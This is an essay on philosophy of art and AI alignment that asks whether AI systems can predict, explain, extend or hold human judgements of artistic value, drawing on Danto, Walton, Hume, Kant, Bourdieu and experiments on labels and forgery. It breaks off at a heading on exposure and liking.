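# Whether AI Systems Can Share Human Cultural Judgements of Value

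## What it would mean for a machine to share a judgement of value

A cultural judgement of value holds that something is good, great or precious, and depends on a community's history and practices as well as on the thing's physical properties. One example is the judgement that the Mona Lisa is a great painting. Two fields are concerned with whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can share such judgements. Philosophers of art have long asked what the judgements rest on. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in keeping with human values, need to know how much of what people value a machine can take on. These researchers mostly discuss moral values, such as human life and wellbeing, but *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem* (Helliwell, 2024) argues that the alignment problem, as usually framed, covers all human values, including aesthetic ones.

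Leonardo da Vinci began the Mona Lisa, a half-length portrait of Lisa del Giocondo in oil on a poplar panel, around 1503. Admirers point to the sitter's enigmatic expression, the monumental composition, the subtle modelling and the sense of atmosphere. A viewer can look for these in the panel itself. But admirers also call these qualities novel, and novelty is a relation between this painting and earlier ones, which a viewer cannot find in the panel. Nor can a viewer find there that Leonardo painted it, that his students were already copying it in his lifetime, or that it later became famous.

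If someone claims that a machine shares the judgement that the Mona Lisa is great, they could mean that it can predict what people will say about the painting, that it can explain why they say it, that it can extend the judgement to new cases, or that it values the painting itself.

### Predicting, explaining, extending and valuing

Predicting a judgement of value means working out in advance what people will say, and a simple program can do this. It could count how often each painting's title appears near the word "masterpiece" in a library of books, and rank the paintings by the count. The Mona Lisa would rank near the top. If the program kept separate counts for different kinds of author, it might even predict where art historians and tourists disagree. Yet it would have no image of the painting and no information about Leonardo, and it could not explain why the painting is great. It would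 produce the same ranking if someone replaced every title in the library with a serial number.

To explain a judgement of value is to give people's reasons for it. In *Art, Understanding, and Mystery*, Kubala (2025) describes artistic understanding as a grasp of the features that make a work good or bad. It involves grasping the work's merits, the plainer facts they depend on, which are often historical, and how they depend on those facts. For the Mona Lisa, the merit might be the elusive expression, the plainer fact the soft shading at the corners of the mouth, and the connection that a viewer cannot settle where the smile ends. A person can know a verdict without understanding it, for instance by hearing it from a friend. Kubala takes up the philosopher Alison Hills's account, on which understanding brings the ability to answer new questions. For example, a teacher who understands why Virginia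 Woolf's *To the Lighthouse* is extraordinary can explain it to students in her own words. A machine that could only reproduce a stock paragraph about Leonardo's shading would soon be unable to answer follow-up questions. But understanding comes in degrees, so a machine might still explain a judgement to some extent, though not well.

Extending a community's judgement means judging new cases as the community would. This is easily confused with predicting what people will say, but it differs when people are wrong by their own standards. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Art* discusses Han van Meegeren's fake Vermeers, which lost their standing once people discovered who had painted them. Before the discovery, a good predictor would have forecast the praise. A machine that could extend the community's judgement would have had to treat the praise as dependent on Vermeer's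 authorship, and withdraw it when the evidence changed.

A store of old reasons may not be enough to judge a new work. The philosopher Arnold Isenberg argued in 1949 that no purely descriptive feature improves every work that has it. A wavelike contour may improve one painting but not another. Stephen Davies has proposed that principles about what makes a work better hold within a type of work, such as Italian Renaissance painting, and John Bender that they hold only as tendencies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009) argues that both proposals face a difficulty, because a critic who draws her principles from observation must already have judged some works good without them. This is less of a problem for a machine that learns from many human verdicts, because people have already made those first judgements. But the tendencies must still hold for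 the new work, and they are most likely to fail when that work is original.

Valuing something means caring about it oneself. *Valuing and Believing Valuable* (Kubala, 2017) starts from four conditions that the philosopher Samuel Scheffler set for valuing something for its own sake. The person must believe that the thing is good or worthy, be prone to a range of emotions about it, feel those emotions as fitting, and treat considerations about it as reasons to act. Someone who values the Mona Lisa would be dismayed to hear it had been damaged, would feel that the dismay was warranted, and might give up a day in Paris to queue for it. Plenty of people believe that the painting is great but meet none of the other conditions. Kubala cites Sigrún Svavarsdóttir's example of the Icelandic sagas, which a reader may judge valuable without being emotionally invested in them. Such a reader need not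 be irrational, because people can in principle judge the value of any number of things but have limited time and feeling to give them.

Kubala argues that people can value something without believing it is valuable, as well as believe something is valuable without valuing it. In Kubala's example, Rafael gets caught up in football during the 2008 European Cup and feels that his disappointment at Germany's defeat is fitting, yet still denies that football is worth anything. If that is possible, then a machine's stated opinions would be poor evidence of what it values, whether it calls something valuable or denies that it is.

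Some philosophers reject the separation between valuing something and believing it valuable. Michael Smith held that they are the same thing, and if that is right, a machine with the right beliefs about the Mona Lisa would already value it. David Lewis objected that this definition is circular unless someone can say what believing valuable consists in. *Valuing and Believing Valuable* offers one of many competing accounts. *Valuing ice cream sandwiches* surveys philosophers who variously require a judgement that the thing is good, a motivation towards it, a range of emotions, or all of these together. Whether a machine can value something depends heavily on which account is correct. If a belief and a steady disposition to act on it are enough, a machine that protected paintings even when doing so hindered its other goals might value them. If valuing requires emotion, we would need to know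 whether machines can have emotions, and a machine's ability to write good art criticism would not show that.

Explaining a standard and extending it to new cases, by contrast, do not require anyone to hold it. *Detached Statements* (McBride, 2017) discusses an Orthodox Jew who asks a Catholic friend, an expert in Rabbinical law, what he should do. The friend tells him what the law requires, and both know that this is not what the friend thinks he really ought to do. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz introduced the term "detached statements" for such remarks. *Detached Statements* defines them as statements about what someone ought to do that do not express acceptance of the point of view behind them. The Catholic friend might well give sound advice on a situation that no rabbi has considered. A machine's statement that the Mona Lisa is great could be detached in the same way and still be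 correct and well supported.

A stricter view, Richard Wollheim's acquaintance principle, holds that judgements of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience of their objects. Taken literally, it implies that a program working from text alone makes no aesthetic judgements. How much the principle excludes depends on what an aesthetic judgement is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) describes two camps. One camp takes it to be a belief, and philosophers disagree over whether a person may form such a belief on someone else's word. The other takes it to be a state of appreciation, in which a person experiences a thing's qualities and finds them worthy, and almost everyone agrees that another person's word alone cannot produce that. Predicting needs no appreciation, while valuing comes close to requiring it because it involves emotions. Explaining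 and extending are harder to place, since some philosophers hold that nobody can grasp the grounds of an aesthetic verdict without experiencing the work or a good substitute. A detailed photograph may often be a good enough substitute, which matters for machines that take in images.

### Aesthetic value and artistic value

People who call the Mona Lisa great are usually praising both its aesthetic value and its artistic value. Aesthetic value is the worth a thing has in being looked at, heard or read, and beauty is the usual example. Sunsets have aesthetic value, and many people would say that some mathematical proofs do too. Artistic value, which a sunset lacks, is the worth of a work as an achievement in art, and it can depend on originality, skill, meaning and influence.

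The philosopher Tomas Kulka distinguishes aesthetic value from artistic value. In his view, aesthetic value comes from a work's intrinsic properties, while artistic value includes aesthetic value but also depends on outside information, such as the work's originality and importance in the history of art. Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, a urinal he exhibited as art, has a great deal of artistic value and very little aesthetic value. It looks practically the same as any other urinal of its kind, so if aesthetic value lies in what people can perceive, they all have the same amount, yet hardly anyone would rank them equally as art. A skilled modern copy of the Mona Lisa, by contrast, has most of the original's aesthetic value but is a minor artistic achievement.

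The distinction between aesthetic and artistic value has critics. Dominic Lopes regards non-aesthetic artistic value as a myth. A painting may give viewers moral wisdom, but so may many things that are not art, and Lopes finds no informative way to say which of a painting's benefits belong to it as art. Louise Hanson replies that artistic value is simply how good a work is as art, and that moral, cognitive and aesthetic merits can all contribute to it. It is not a separate ingredient, just as a university is not something separate from its departments, libraries and staff. James Shelley would instead broaden the aesthetic to include properties such as daring and wit, since *Fountain* strikes people as daring and ordinary urinals do not.

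This dispute matters less to the question about machines than one might expect. Shelley counts the daring of *Fountain* as aesthetic and Kulka would count its originality as artistic, but a judge who examines only the porcelain will miss both. Similarly, Lopes ties an artwork's value to the kind of art it belongs to, and no visible difference between *Fountain* and its twin would reveal that kind.

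Cultural judgements of value extend well beyond art. Arielli (2024), in *Made by and for humans?*, compares a handmade vase with one from Ikea. People often prize the handmade vase for the time and practised technique that went into it, and they dislike factory goods with imitation irregularities, even when the imitation is good. They care about part of the vase's provenance, which is an object's history, including who made it, when, how, and who has owned it.

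Hullman, Holtzman and Gelman (2023) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment* that visitors interpret museum pieces in ways that art historians and critics developed over time to serve particular social functions, not through an innate human faculty. A newcomer who wanted to judge as a community does would therefore have to learn both the object's history and how the community uses it.

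### The imagined observer and existing models

Two very different machines turn up in arguments about whether AI can judge art, and people often confuse them.

One hypothetical observer perceives every physical property of an object but knows nothing of human history. In front of the Mona Lisa, it could register the thickness of every layer of paint and the light that each point reflects, but it would not know that Leonardo existed, that people make pictures of one another, or that anybody admires this one. It could not tell that *Fountain* is an artwork and the urinal next to it is not. It would be even worse at predicting human verdicts than the crude program that counts titles, because it has never encountered a verdict.

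The other kind of machine is in daily use. A language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by repeating this prediction. A vision-language model takes in images and text and answers in text, so a user can show it a photograph of a painting and ask what is good about it. The strengths and weaknesses of these models are nearly the opposite of the imagined observer's. They receive at most an image, with far less physical detail, but their training material includes vast amounts of human writing, including much of what people have written about Leonardo, Duchamp and the reasons for admiring them. No model has lived a human life, growing up among people who cared about paintings or standing in a crowd at the Louvre.

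An argument against the imagined observer may therefore not apply to existing models. The usual argument is that a work's greatness depends partly on facts about human history, and that the observer cannot judge that greatness because it has no access to those facts. It is not obvious that a language model lacks this access, because historians have written many of the facts down. Hullman and colleagues point out that museum visitors also rely on written context when they read the placard beside a painting. Reaching the same conclusion about a language model requires a further premise, for example that written facts are useful only to someone who has taken part in the practices they describe. That premise may be true, but it needs its own argument. Conversely, if a language model judged paintings well, that would not show that the imagined observer could.

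David Hume held that artists address their works to particular audiences at particular times, and that a critic must put herself in the position of that audience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to Andy Warhol's *Brillo Boxes*, which look more or less like the cartons that delivered Brillo pads to supermarkets. An eighteenth-century theorist of taste would not have known what to make of them, because he lived too early to know the art that surrounded them. On this account the theorist lacked information, which people can pass on in writing. But if putting oneself in an audience's position takes more than information, reading may never be enough.

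Developers also train models on a more direct record of human verdicts, called preference data, which records which of two or more options people chose or rated higher. They often collect it by asking people to rank several answers to the same request. Value learning is the broader aim of getting an AI system to infer what people value from their behaviour, choices or words, so that it can act on it. A record that most raters preferred one portrait to another leaves out their reasons. Preference data is therefore most directly useful for predicting verdicts, and a model that fits it closely might still explain those verdicts badly, or make wrong predictions about a kind of portrait that the raters never saw.

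This raises the questions of what the imagined observer lacks, given that it misses nothing physical, whether text can supply all of it or some comes only with living a human life, and whether the lack matters. An AI system that acts on people's behalf may need to recognise what they hold precious without holding it precious itself. Helliwell argues that people should not want AI to be fully aligned with them on aesthetic value.

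## What an object's appearance leaves out

Philosophers of art argue that the imagined observer, which perceives everything about an object except its history, would misjudge some artworks. Two objects can look exactly the same and yet differ in artistic value. A judge given only their appearance must give both the same score, so at least one of the scores is wrong.

The argument applies to any judge, human or machine, however intelligent. A judge could toss a coin to give the two objects different scores, but it would have no way to tell which one deserved the higher score. Nearly all the disagreement is about whether such pairs exist.

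### Objects that look the same

Andy Warhol exhibited his *Brillo Boxes*, made of painted plywood, in 1964. In *The Artworld*, the philosopher Danto (1964) asked why these were art when the cardboard cartons in a supermarket stockroom were not. The material does not explain the difference, because the Brillo company could have switched to plywood without making art, and Warhol could have used cardboard. Craft does not explain it either. Someone who carved pebbles out of stone and called the result *Gravel Pile* might cite the labour to justify the price, but the labour would not explain why it was art. Danto answered that a theory of art makes the difference, and that to see the boxes as art, a viewer must know a good deal of that theory and of the history of recent New York painting.

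Danto invented a philistine called Testadura, who looks at a white canvas with a black line across it and protests that he sees only paint. Danto agrees that paint is all anybody sees, so nobody could help Testadura by pointing to a spot on the canvas. He lacks "something the eye cannot decry", which Danto describes as an atmosphere of artistic theory and a knowledge of art history.

The canvas comes from a thought experiment about titles. Two painters decorate opposite walls of a science library, one with *Newton's First Law* and the other with *Newton's Third Law*, and both paint a black horizontal line on a white background. In the *First Law*, the line is the path of a particle that no force acts on, so the white area is a single space that continues past the edges of the picture. In the *Third Law*, the line is where two masses press against each other, so the picture contains two solid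 bodies whose edges can be the edges of the picture. A critic who admired the feeling of endless space would be right only about the *First Law*.

*The Artworld* is mainly about what makes something art, and Danto sets aside whether the Brillo boxes are any good. An argument about value works better with a pair of artworks, and Danto later imagined a gallery of canvases that are all the same size and shade of red. In Nanay's (2015) version, from *Cognitive penetration and the gallery of indiscernibles*, a counterrevolutionary Russian émigré painted one called *Red Square*, and another is titled *The Israelites Crossing the Red Sea*. Sedivy (2018), in *Aesthetic Properties, History and Perception*, notes that the gallery also holds a canvas that an important artist had only prepared for later work, and one that is not an artwork. A critic could easily find one of these paintings witty and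 another derivative.

Objects that look alike are rarely identical. Warhol's boxes are wooden, and an observer with perfect senses could tell them from the cardboard cartons they imitate. But telling two things apart is not a reason to rank one above the other. The same observer would also notice the difference between cartons from two paper mills, and wouldn't know which difference people care about.

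### The size of the error

Suppose experts give an artwork 9 out of 10 and give 2 to an ordinary object that looks identical. A judge that relies only on appearance must give both the same score. If it gives 9, it is right about the artwork but wrong by 7 about the other object. A score of 5.5 makes the larger error as small as possible, but it is still wrong by 3.5 for each object. For any two objects that look identical, the judge's score will be wrong for at least one of them by at least half the gap between their correct scores.

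If two objects look identical but experts score one 9 and the other 2, no number of photographs will help a judge that sees only images tell them apart. Even a million photographs of each would only let it estimate the average score, 5.5, more precisely. Adding one fact about provenance, such as that Warhol made the first object, makes the two inputs different. A judge that has learned what that fact implies can then match the experts' scores exactly.

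Overall statistics can hide this failure. Suppose there are 999 ordinary cartons for every artwork that looks like them. A judge that minimises its average squared error will give every object a score of about 2.007. That score will be almost exactly right for the 999 cartons but nearly 7 points too low for the artwork. A machine could therefore do very well on a large test and still miss the only object that the experts thought was great.

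To score the two boxes differently, a judge needs both general knowledge and a fact about the particular object. A judge that knew the entire history of art would still have to give both boxes the same score if it received only an identical picture of each. Knowing that Warhol made one of them would not help an observer who had never heard of Warhol and did not know why it matters who made something. A photograph might supply the particular fact by accident, for example by showing the gallery around the box.

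The relevant facts can also change while the object stays the same. Danto imagines that critics describe paintings by only two features, whether they are representational and whether they are expressionist, which allows four styles. If an artist makes a third feature matter, there are eight. Critics can then describe every earlier painting as having or lacking the new feature, and compare it with new work in a way nobody had thought of before. A judge whose information stopped in 1900 would not know some of what people now find interesting about Raphael.

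### Walton's categories of art

Kendall Walton's "Categories of Art" (1970) argues that looks are not enough even for ordinary paintings, which are less unusual than Brillo boxes and red squares. Savčić (2025), in *Artworks or Aesthetic Objects?*, sets out the argument, which begins by sorting a work's perceptible features according to a category such as painting. A standard feature is one that a work needs to belong to the category, as a painting needs to be flat. A variable feature, such as a painting's particular colours, doesn't affect whether the work belongs. A contra-standard feature, such as an object sticking out of the canvas, tends to disqualify it. Walton claims that how a work strikes people depends partly on which of its features are standard for them and which are variable.

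Walton imagines a society that has no painting but makes works of art called guernicas. Every guernica has the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica*, but its surface is moulded like a relief map, rolling in some and jagged in others. Picasso's own picture would count as a perfectly flat guernica. People in this society would take its figures for granted, since every guernica has them, and would notice its flatness. Walton supposes that they would find it cold, lifeless or perhaps restful, whereas people who see it as a painting find it violent and dynamic.

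Walton did not think that both reactions were equally correct. On his view, a work has the aesthetic properties that people perceive in it when they perceive it in the right category. Four considerations help to decide which category is right:

- how many of the category's standard features the work has
- whether the work comes off better when people see it that way
- whether the artist intended or expected people to see it that way
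- whether the category was established in the artist's society

The last two are facts about history. Fifty years later, Walton still held in *Aesthetic Properties* that examining only the work will not reveal its aesthetic properties, and that people perceive those properties rather than infer them.

Daniel Nathan objected that the first consideration, how well a work fits a category, usually settles which category is right without any history. Arnold Schoenberg's early twelve-tone pieces belonged to no category that his society recognised, but they fitted the traditional ones so badly that a sensitive critic could have proposed a new one just by listening. Walton replied that any work fits countless categories, most of them absurd. Stravinsky's *The Owl and the Pussycat*, for example, fits perfectly into the category of works whose first, seventeenth and twenty-first harmonic intervals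 are major seconds, among other peculiarities. Nathan has a point, because a judge that knew many works but nothing about their makers could probably guess the right category much of the time. But it could not tell apart two objects that look the same, because their features would lead it to the same category for both.

In some cases no fact would settle which category a work should be seen in. Walton thought this was probably true of Alberto Giacometti's thin metal figures. They look emaciated if seen simply as sculptures, but a critic who saw them as belonging to a category of thin metal sculptures might instead notice the expressive positions of their limbs. Savčić argues that images from AICAN, an art-generating program, have no correct category at all, because its training penalises imitation of established styles and no artist's intention lies behind any particular image. If that is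 right, a machine that failed to find the correct judgement of an AICAN image would not be missing anything that human critics have.

### Forgery

In 1937 the art historian Abraham Bredius announced the discovery of *The Supper at Emmaus* and praised it as perhaps Vermeer's greatest work. It was one of van Meegeren's fakes, but he did not confess until 1945. The experts' opinion of the painting then changed although its surface had not, so a prediction of their opinion based on the surface alone would have been wrong either before the confession or after it.

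Physical evidence can expose a forgery. Van Meegeren had hardened his paint with a synthetic resin that did not exist in the seventeenth century. An observer that perceived everything physical would detect the resin, but to conclude that the picture was a fake, it would need to know when Vermeer lived and when chemists invented the resin. It would also need to know that people care whether Vermeer painted the picture.

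The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Languages of Art* (1968) that an original and a forgery can differ aesthetically even for a viewer who cannot tell them apart by looking. Once she knows that one is a forgery, she knows there may be a difference she could learn to see, and this changes how she looks at both pictures now. Van Meegeren's forged Vermeers support his argument. After experts had separated them from the real Vermeers, the fakes came to look obviously alike, even to people with little training. But Goodman's argument relies on differences that a viewer could eventually see, so it is weaker than Danto's. A machine with sensitive enough vision might sort the pictures into two groups unaided, though someone would still have to tell it which group was Vermeer's.

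Walton explains why forgery matters without appealing to any such hidden differences. He argues that people do not usually perceive a picture as a forgery, because forgeries share no particular look. But whether a picture is forged can affect which categories are right for it, and so which aesthetic properties it has.

### The formalist reply

Formalists deny that things that look the same can differ in value as art. Clive Bell argued in *Art* (1914) that all visual art shares "significant form", an arrangement of lines and colours that moves the viewer, and that people need no knowledge of life or history to appreciate it. On this view, the fake *Emmaus* is as good as it was in 1937, and *Fountain* is no better than an identical urinal. Formalists would say that people who disagree are confusing artistic value with historical importance or price.

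A formalist can hold this position consistently, but people value *Fountain* above its twin, so a machine that followed Bell would get their judgements wrong even if Bell was right about what they ought to think. To defend a machine that judges by appearance, a formalist would have to claim that it improves on human judgement, not that it shares it.

Nick Zangwill defends a moderate formalism that fits people's judgements better. As Savčić describes it, Zangwill divides aesthetic properties into formal ones, such as elegance and delicacy, which depend only on things like line, colour and sound, and non-formal ones, which depend partly on a work's history. He accepts that representational works and works that refer to their context have non-formal properties, but rejects Walton's suggestion that every aesthetic judgement depends on a category. He thinks people who call a flat guernica lifeless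 mean that it is lifeless for a guernica, just as a seal can be dynamic for a Minoan seal but less dynamic than most Mycenaean ones. On this view, Picasso's painting and a flat guernica would be equally lively, and people would merely be comparing them with different things.

Savčić objects that if liveliness lies on a single scale and guernicas are livelier as a class, no painting could be livelier than the most lifeless guernica, but two classes can differ on average and still overlap. Savčić's stronger objection is that Zangwill never gives a definite list of formal properties, and that liveliness, on which his reply depends, is missing from the examples he does give. Zangwill's reply also seems to miss part of Walton's example. The imagined society compares the picture with livelier things, but it also responds to the picture's flatness, which people who see it as a painting ignore.

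If Zangwill is right, the argument from identical objects applies to fewer works. It still holds, because it needs only one identical pair that differs in value, and he accepts that history affects some works. A judge with only images might then reliably assess the delicacy of an abstract pattern but be unable to assess *Fountain*.

Some philosophers question whether identical surfaces always look the same. Danto concluded that people interpret artworks rather than perceive their aesthetic properties, partly because he thought that knowledge cannot influence vision. Sedivy disagrees. In her example, a customer in an expensive paint shop sees a large grey canvas and finds the shade too gloomy for a living room. She then learns that the shop is an art installation. Sedivy thinks the customer now sees something different, even though the surface has not changed. Nanay suggests this may happen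 because what people take a painting to be about influences which parts of it they attend to, and attention affects how things look. If so, Danto was wrong about perception, but the customer still had to learn something she could not have learned by looking at the canvas.

### Experiments on labels and originals

These arguments rely on philosophers' intuitions about imaginary cases. Psychologists have tested whether people value the same image differently when they believe different things about its origin. Kirk and colleagues (2009), in *Modulation of aesthetic value by semantic context*, showed artworks to people in a brain scanner and labelled each image at random as coming from a gallery or from a computer. People rated the images significantly higher when they had the gallery label. Since the labels were random, differences between the images cannot explain the result. *The Influence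 of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* describes what appears to be the same experiment, with 200 abstract artworks and art novices as participants.

In *Where does the bias begin?*, participants rated artworks as less pleasing when the label named an AI rather than a human as the creator. The difference was 0.24 points when they saw only the label and 0.19 when they also received a cue about the work's meaning.

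Not every label has a measurable effect. *Is it the picture or is it the frame?* compared paintings labelled as belonging to the Museum of Modern Art in New York with others labelled as coming from an adult education centre. Participants judged 64% of the first group and 59% of the second positively, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.246). With only about 17 participants, the study could easily have missed a small effect. Its labels also differed less, since both suggest that a person made the painting.

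In *Art and authenticity*, Newman and Bloom (2012) asked why people value originals more than identical duplicates. In five experiments, participants read about an original object that someone had duplicated. The researchers varied the type of object, such as a painting or a piece of furniture, and how each version came to be made. They found evidence that people value an original both as a unique creative performance and because the artist physically touched it, an effect psychologists call contagion. The scenarios were hypothetical, so the experiments show what people say they would value rather than what they would pay for.

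*The Vanity of Small Differences* argues that even if contagion has magical roots, it does not clearly lead people away from correct judgements about art. A formalist might say that contagion proves the preference for originals irrational, because it sounds like magical thinking. This dispute makes no difference to a machine that only has to predict what people will say, but it matters for one that has to extend their judgements to new cases, because that machine would need to identify which of these habits people would stand by on reflection.

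Outside the laboratory, people often see images without labels and have to guess where they came from. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people tried to tell which of 50 pictures a human had made. AI had generated 26 of them. The median score was 60%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so the pictures' appearance gave most people little information about their origin. Participants also named a favourite. They judged their own favourite human-made 76.6% of the time, whereas other participants judged the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after adjusting for how often each person answered "human" and how human each picture looked to everyone. The association was positive for all 50 pictures.

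AI had made slightly more than half of the favourite pictures, so people were not detecting human work by its beauty. Even among participants with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-made favourite, and 80% of those believed that a person had made it. The study cannot establish whether people liked these pictures because they thought a person had made them, or the reverse. The participants were also self-selected readers of a single blog.

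Chen and colleagues also reanalysed a poetry experiment that does show an effect of belief. The experimenters randomly told some participants that ten poems were by named poets and told others that an AI program had written them. The first group rated the same poems 0.81 points higher on a seven-point scale. A judge that scored the poems from their words alone would therefore be off by at least 0.4 points, on average, for one of the two groups, much less than the 3.5 points in the invented example. Origin seems to shift people's ratings of most works only modestly, and to matter far more in special cases such as forgeries and *Fountain*.

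### Exhibited and non-exhibited properties

Computer scientists met a similar problem when they trained neural networks to classify art. They usually used convolutional neural networks, which learn to sort images by patterns in their pixels. In *Inching Towards Automated Understanding of the Meaning of Art*, Doboli, Zahedi and Gholamrezaei (2023) distinguish an artwork's exhibited properties, such as form, colour and scene, from its non-exhibited ones, such as the artist's intention and how observers understand the work. Renaissance paintings are rich in exhibited properties, whereas much of what matters in abstract paintings is non-exhibited. Doboli and colleagues report earlier experiments in which these networks did well on art defined mainly by its exhibited properties, but could not correctly distinguish works with complex non-exhibited properties.

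Doboli and colleagues also describe a comparison of seven networks on three collections of art. The networks relied mostly on colour, and for some styles they were about as accurate as human experts. Networks of this kind had trouble separating Impressionism from Post-Impressionism, Mannerism from Baroque, and Abstract Expressionism from Art Informel, its European counterpart. Doboli and colleagues propose adding components that represent a culture's goals, beliefs and expectations. Their example is Piet Mondrian, whose paintings are visually simple but have complex meanings.

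These failures are weaker evidence than they may seem. Impressionist and Post-Impressionist paintings usually do look different, and people who know them can often tell them apart by eye, so a better network might learn to do so from images alone. It would be certain to fail only if the paintings looked the same. The networks were also image classifiers with no access to titles, dates or criticism, so the results may not apply to vision-language models, which also take in text.

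### Information that words can carry

In all these examples, a few words are enough to say which object is which. The titles of Danto's two frescoes differ by a single word. A museum label can identify a box as Warhol's, and a newspaper can report that van Meegeren has confessed. Text can also change what people think of an image. *Artistic-Value Descriptions Are Associated with Higher Aesthetic Ratings than Social-Value Descriptions* found that people's ratings of AI-generated variants of classical paintings varied with the kind of text that accompanied them.

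It is less clear that words can supply the general knowledge a judge needs to use such facts. Danto writes that Testadura must master the way of identifying things that people use when they point at a white dab in a painting and call it Icarus, and remarks that children pick it up easily. Walton says that people learn to perceive works in a category mainly through exposure to other works in it, and perceiving them this way is a skill rather than a set of facts. But a machine can also be exposed to other works, if its developers train it on enough pictures.

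The argument from identical objects proves that an observer who knows only what an object looks like lacks information that some judgements of value depend on. Someone might still be able to give the observer that information in words.

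## What people mean when they call a work great

What someone would have to tell the observer depends on what makes a work great. If greatness is something that experienced people detect in a work, the observer needs their experience, or at least their verdicts. If greatness is a work's place in the history of art, the observer needs to know that history. If critics and museums make works great by treating them as great, a record of what they praised and exhibited would be enough. Philosophers and sociologists have defended versions of all three views.

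### Hume's true judges

Hume's essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757) argues that some people's responses to art count for more than others'. Hume accepted that a feeling cannot be true or false, which seems to make one reader's pleasure in a poem as good as another's, but he thought it absurd to rank John Ogilby, a minor poet, as high as John Milton. He defined the standard of taste as the verdict that true judges reach together. A true judge has good sense, a delicate taste, practice in the art, experience of comparing works, and no prejudice.

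Hume explains delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from the same barrel. Both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. Critics rarely have physical evidence like the key, but Hume thought that general rules of art could serve the same purpose. A critic who admits that a feature spoils one poem, where its effect is obvious, cannot consistently deny that it harms another, where its effect is fainter. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume’s Standard of Taste* counts these rules and the judges' joint verdict as two separate standards, and asks why Hume needed both.

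Hume also relied on the test of time. Homer pleased readers in ancient Athens and Rome, and still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later. Fashion, envy or a powerful patron can explain why people praise or attack a living poet. These influences fade, so praise that outlasts them is probably due at least partly to the poem itself.

Critics of Hume say that his account is circular. Good art is whatever true judges approve of, but true judges are people with practice in good art, so nobody can identify either without knowing the other. The philosopher Peter Kivy replied in 1967 that people can recognise good sense, delicacy and freedom from prejudice outside art, so at most two of the five qualities Hume requires of a true judge make the account circular. Another reply relies on the test of time. Homer's long success shows that his poems are good without anyone consulting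 a true judge. People can then find reliable critics by seeing who responds well to Homer and similar works, and trust those critics about new poems.

Following the second reply, developers could train a machine by giving more weight to critics who do well at judging long-admired works, instead of treating every rater alike. But this method relies on the test of time, and Hume's own examples cast doubt on that test. He thought it just as absurd to rank John Bunyan with Joseph Addison as to rank Ogilby with Milton, yet many later critics have put Bunyan above Addison. The test also assumes that old works survive because they please people, when some may please people because schools and museums have kept them in view.

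### Kant's demand for agreement

Immanuel Kant thought that when we call something beautiful, we mean that other people ought to agree. He argued in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790) that someone who calls a wine pleasant should be content to add "to me", but someone who calls a building beautiful cannot add this without taking the judgement back. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Taste* summarises his view as being that taste is subjective, but beautiful objects seem to have universal appeal.

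Someone who makes this claim is demanding agreement, not predicting it. A person can call a building beautiful while knowing that most of the town hates it, because she means that they ought to like it. Kant defends the demand in two steps. First, her pleasure does not depend on anything she wants from the building, so she has no private reason for it. Second, it comes from a free interplay of imagination and understanding, faculties every human being has, so everyone should be able to feel it. The second step is weaker than it looks, because two people can have the same faculties and still differ in which buildings prompt that interplay, especially if they grew up among different buildings.

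Kant also denied that anyone can prove a thing beautiful. He describes a young poet who keeps believing in his poem although the public and his friends dislike it, and who changes his mind only later, when practice has sharpened his own judgement. On this view, a survey cannot settle whether the poem is beautiful. A machine's perfect forecast of the survey would show who likes the poem, but not who ought to like it. And because the judgement rests on the judge's own pleasure, a machine that felt no pleasure could only make the kind of detached statement that the Catholic friend makes about Rabbinical law.

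### Achievement within a tradition

Kant held that great art requires genius as well as beauty, and that a genius must be original. Because nonsense can also be original, he added that the work must be exemplary, meaning that it sets a standard for others. *Quantifying Creativity in Art Networks* (Elgammal and Saleh, 2015) cites this passage from Kant to support its definition of a creative work as both original and influential.

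Picasso's *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon* (1907) meets both conditions. Its flat space and its borrowings from non-European art were new in Paris, and they led to Cubism. Dates matter so much to greatness in this sense because the same picture, painted by a student today, would be competent and rather old-fashioned.

Influence is the more puzzling condition, because it happens after the artist has finished. Picasso did not show the painting publicly until 1916. Suppose a fire had destroyed it in 1907, before any other painter saw it. Someone who thinks influence is part of greatness must say the fire would have made it a lesser painting. Someone who thinks influence is only evidence of greatness can say it was just as great, but people would never have found out. If influence is only evidence, a good enough judge could know today whether a painting finished this morning is great, but if it is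 part of greatness, nobody can know yet, and a machine is no worse off than a curator.

### Institutions and class

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu looked for the source of greatness outside the work. *Distinction* (1979) draws on a survey of 1,217 people in France in the 1960s, in which university teachers and artists tended to choose Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier* as a favourite, while manual workers more often chose *The Blue Danube*. Bourdieu argued that families and schools hand down the ability to enjoy difficult works, that this ability marks people's class, and that the dominant class gets to present its own taste as good taste. He also argued that artists' reputations come from dealers, critics and museums, whose authority to declare something valuable rests on other people's belief in that authority.

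Howard Becker's *Art Worlds* (1982) focuses less on class. Becker describes art as the joint work of many people, including those who make the paint, hang the pictures, write the reviews and come to look. A work's reputation comes from everything they do, so an excellent sculpture that is too heavy for museum floors, or an excellent novel in a language few critics read, is unlikely to gain one.

These accounts explain how van Meegeren's *Supper at Emmaus* could fall from favour without changing. But a belief with a social explanation can still be true, as with the multiplication tables people learn at school. Hume could accept Bourdieu's survey results, since practice in an art takes time and money, and richer people have more of both. The sociologists' case is much stronger if slightly different events would have led institutions to make some other work just as famous. Researchers have found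 several ways to investigate this.

### Exposure and liking

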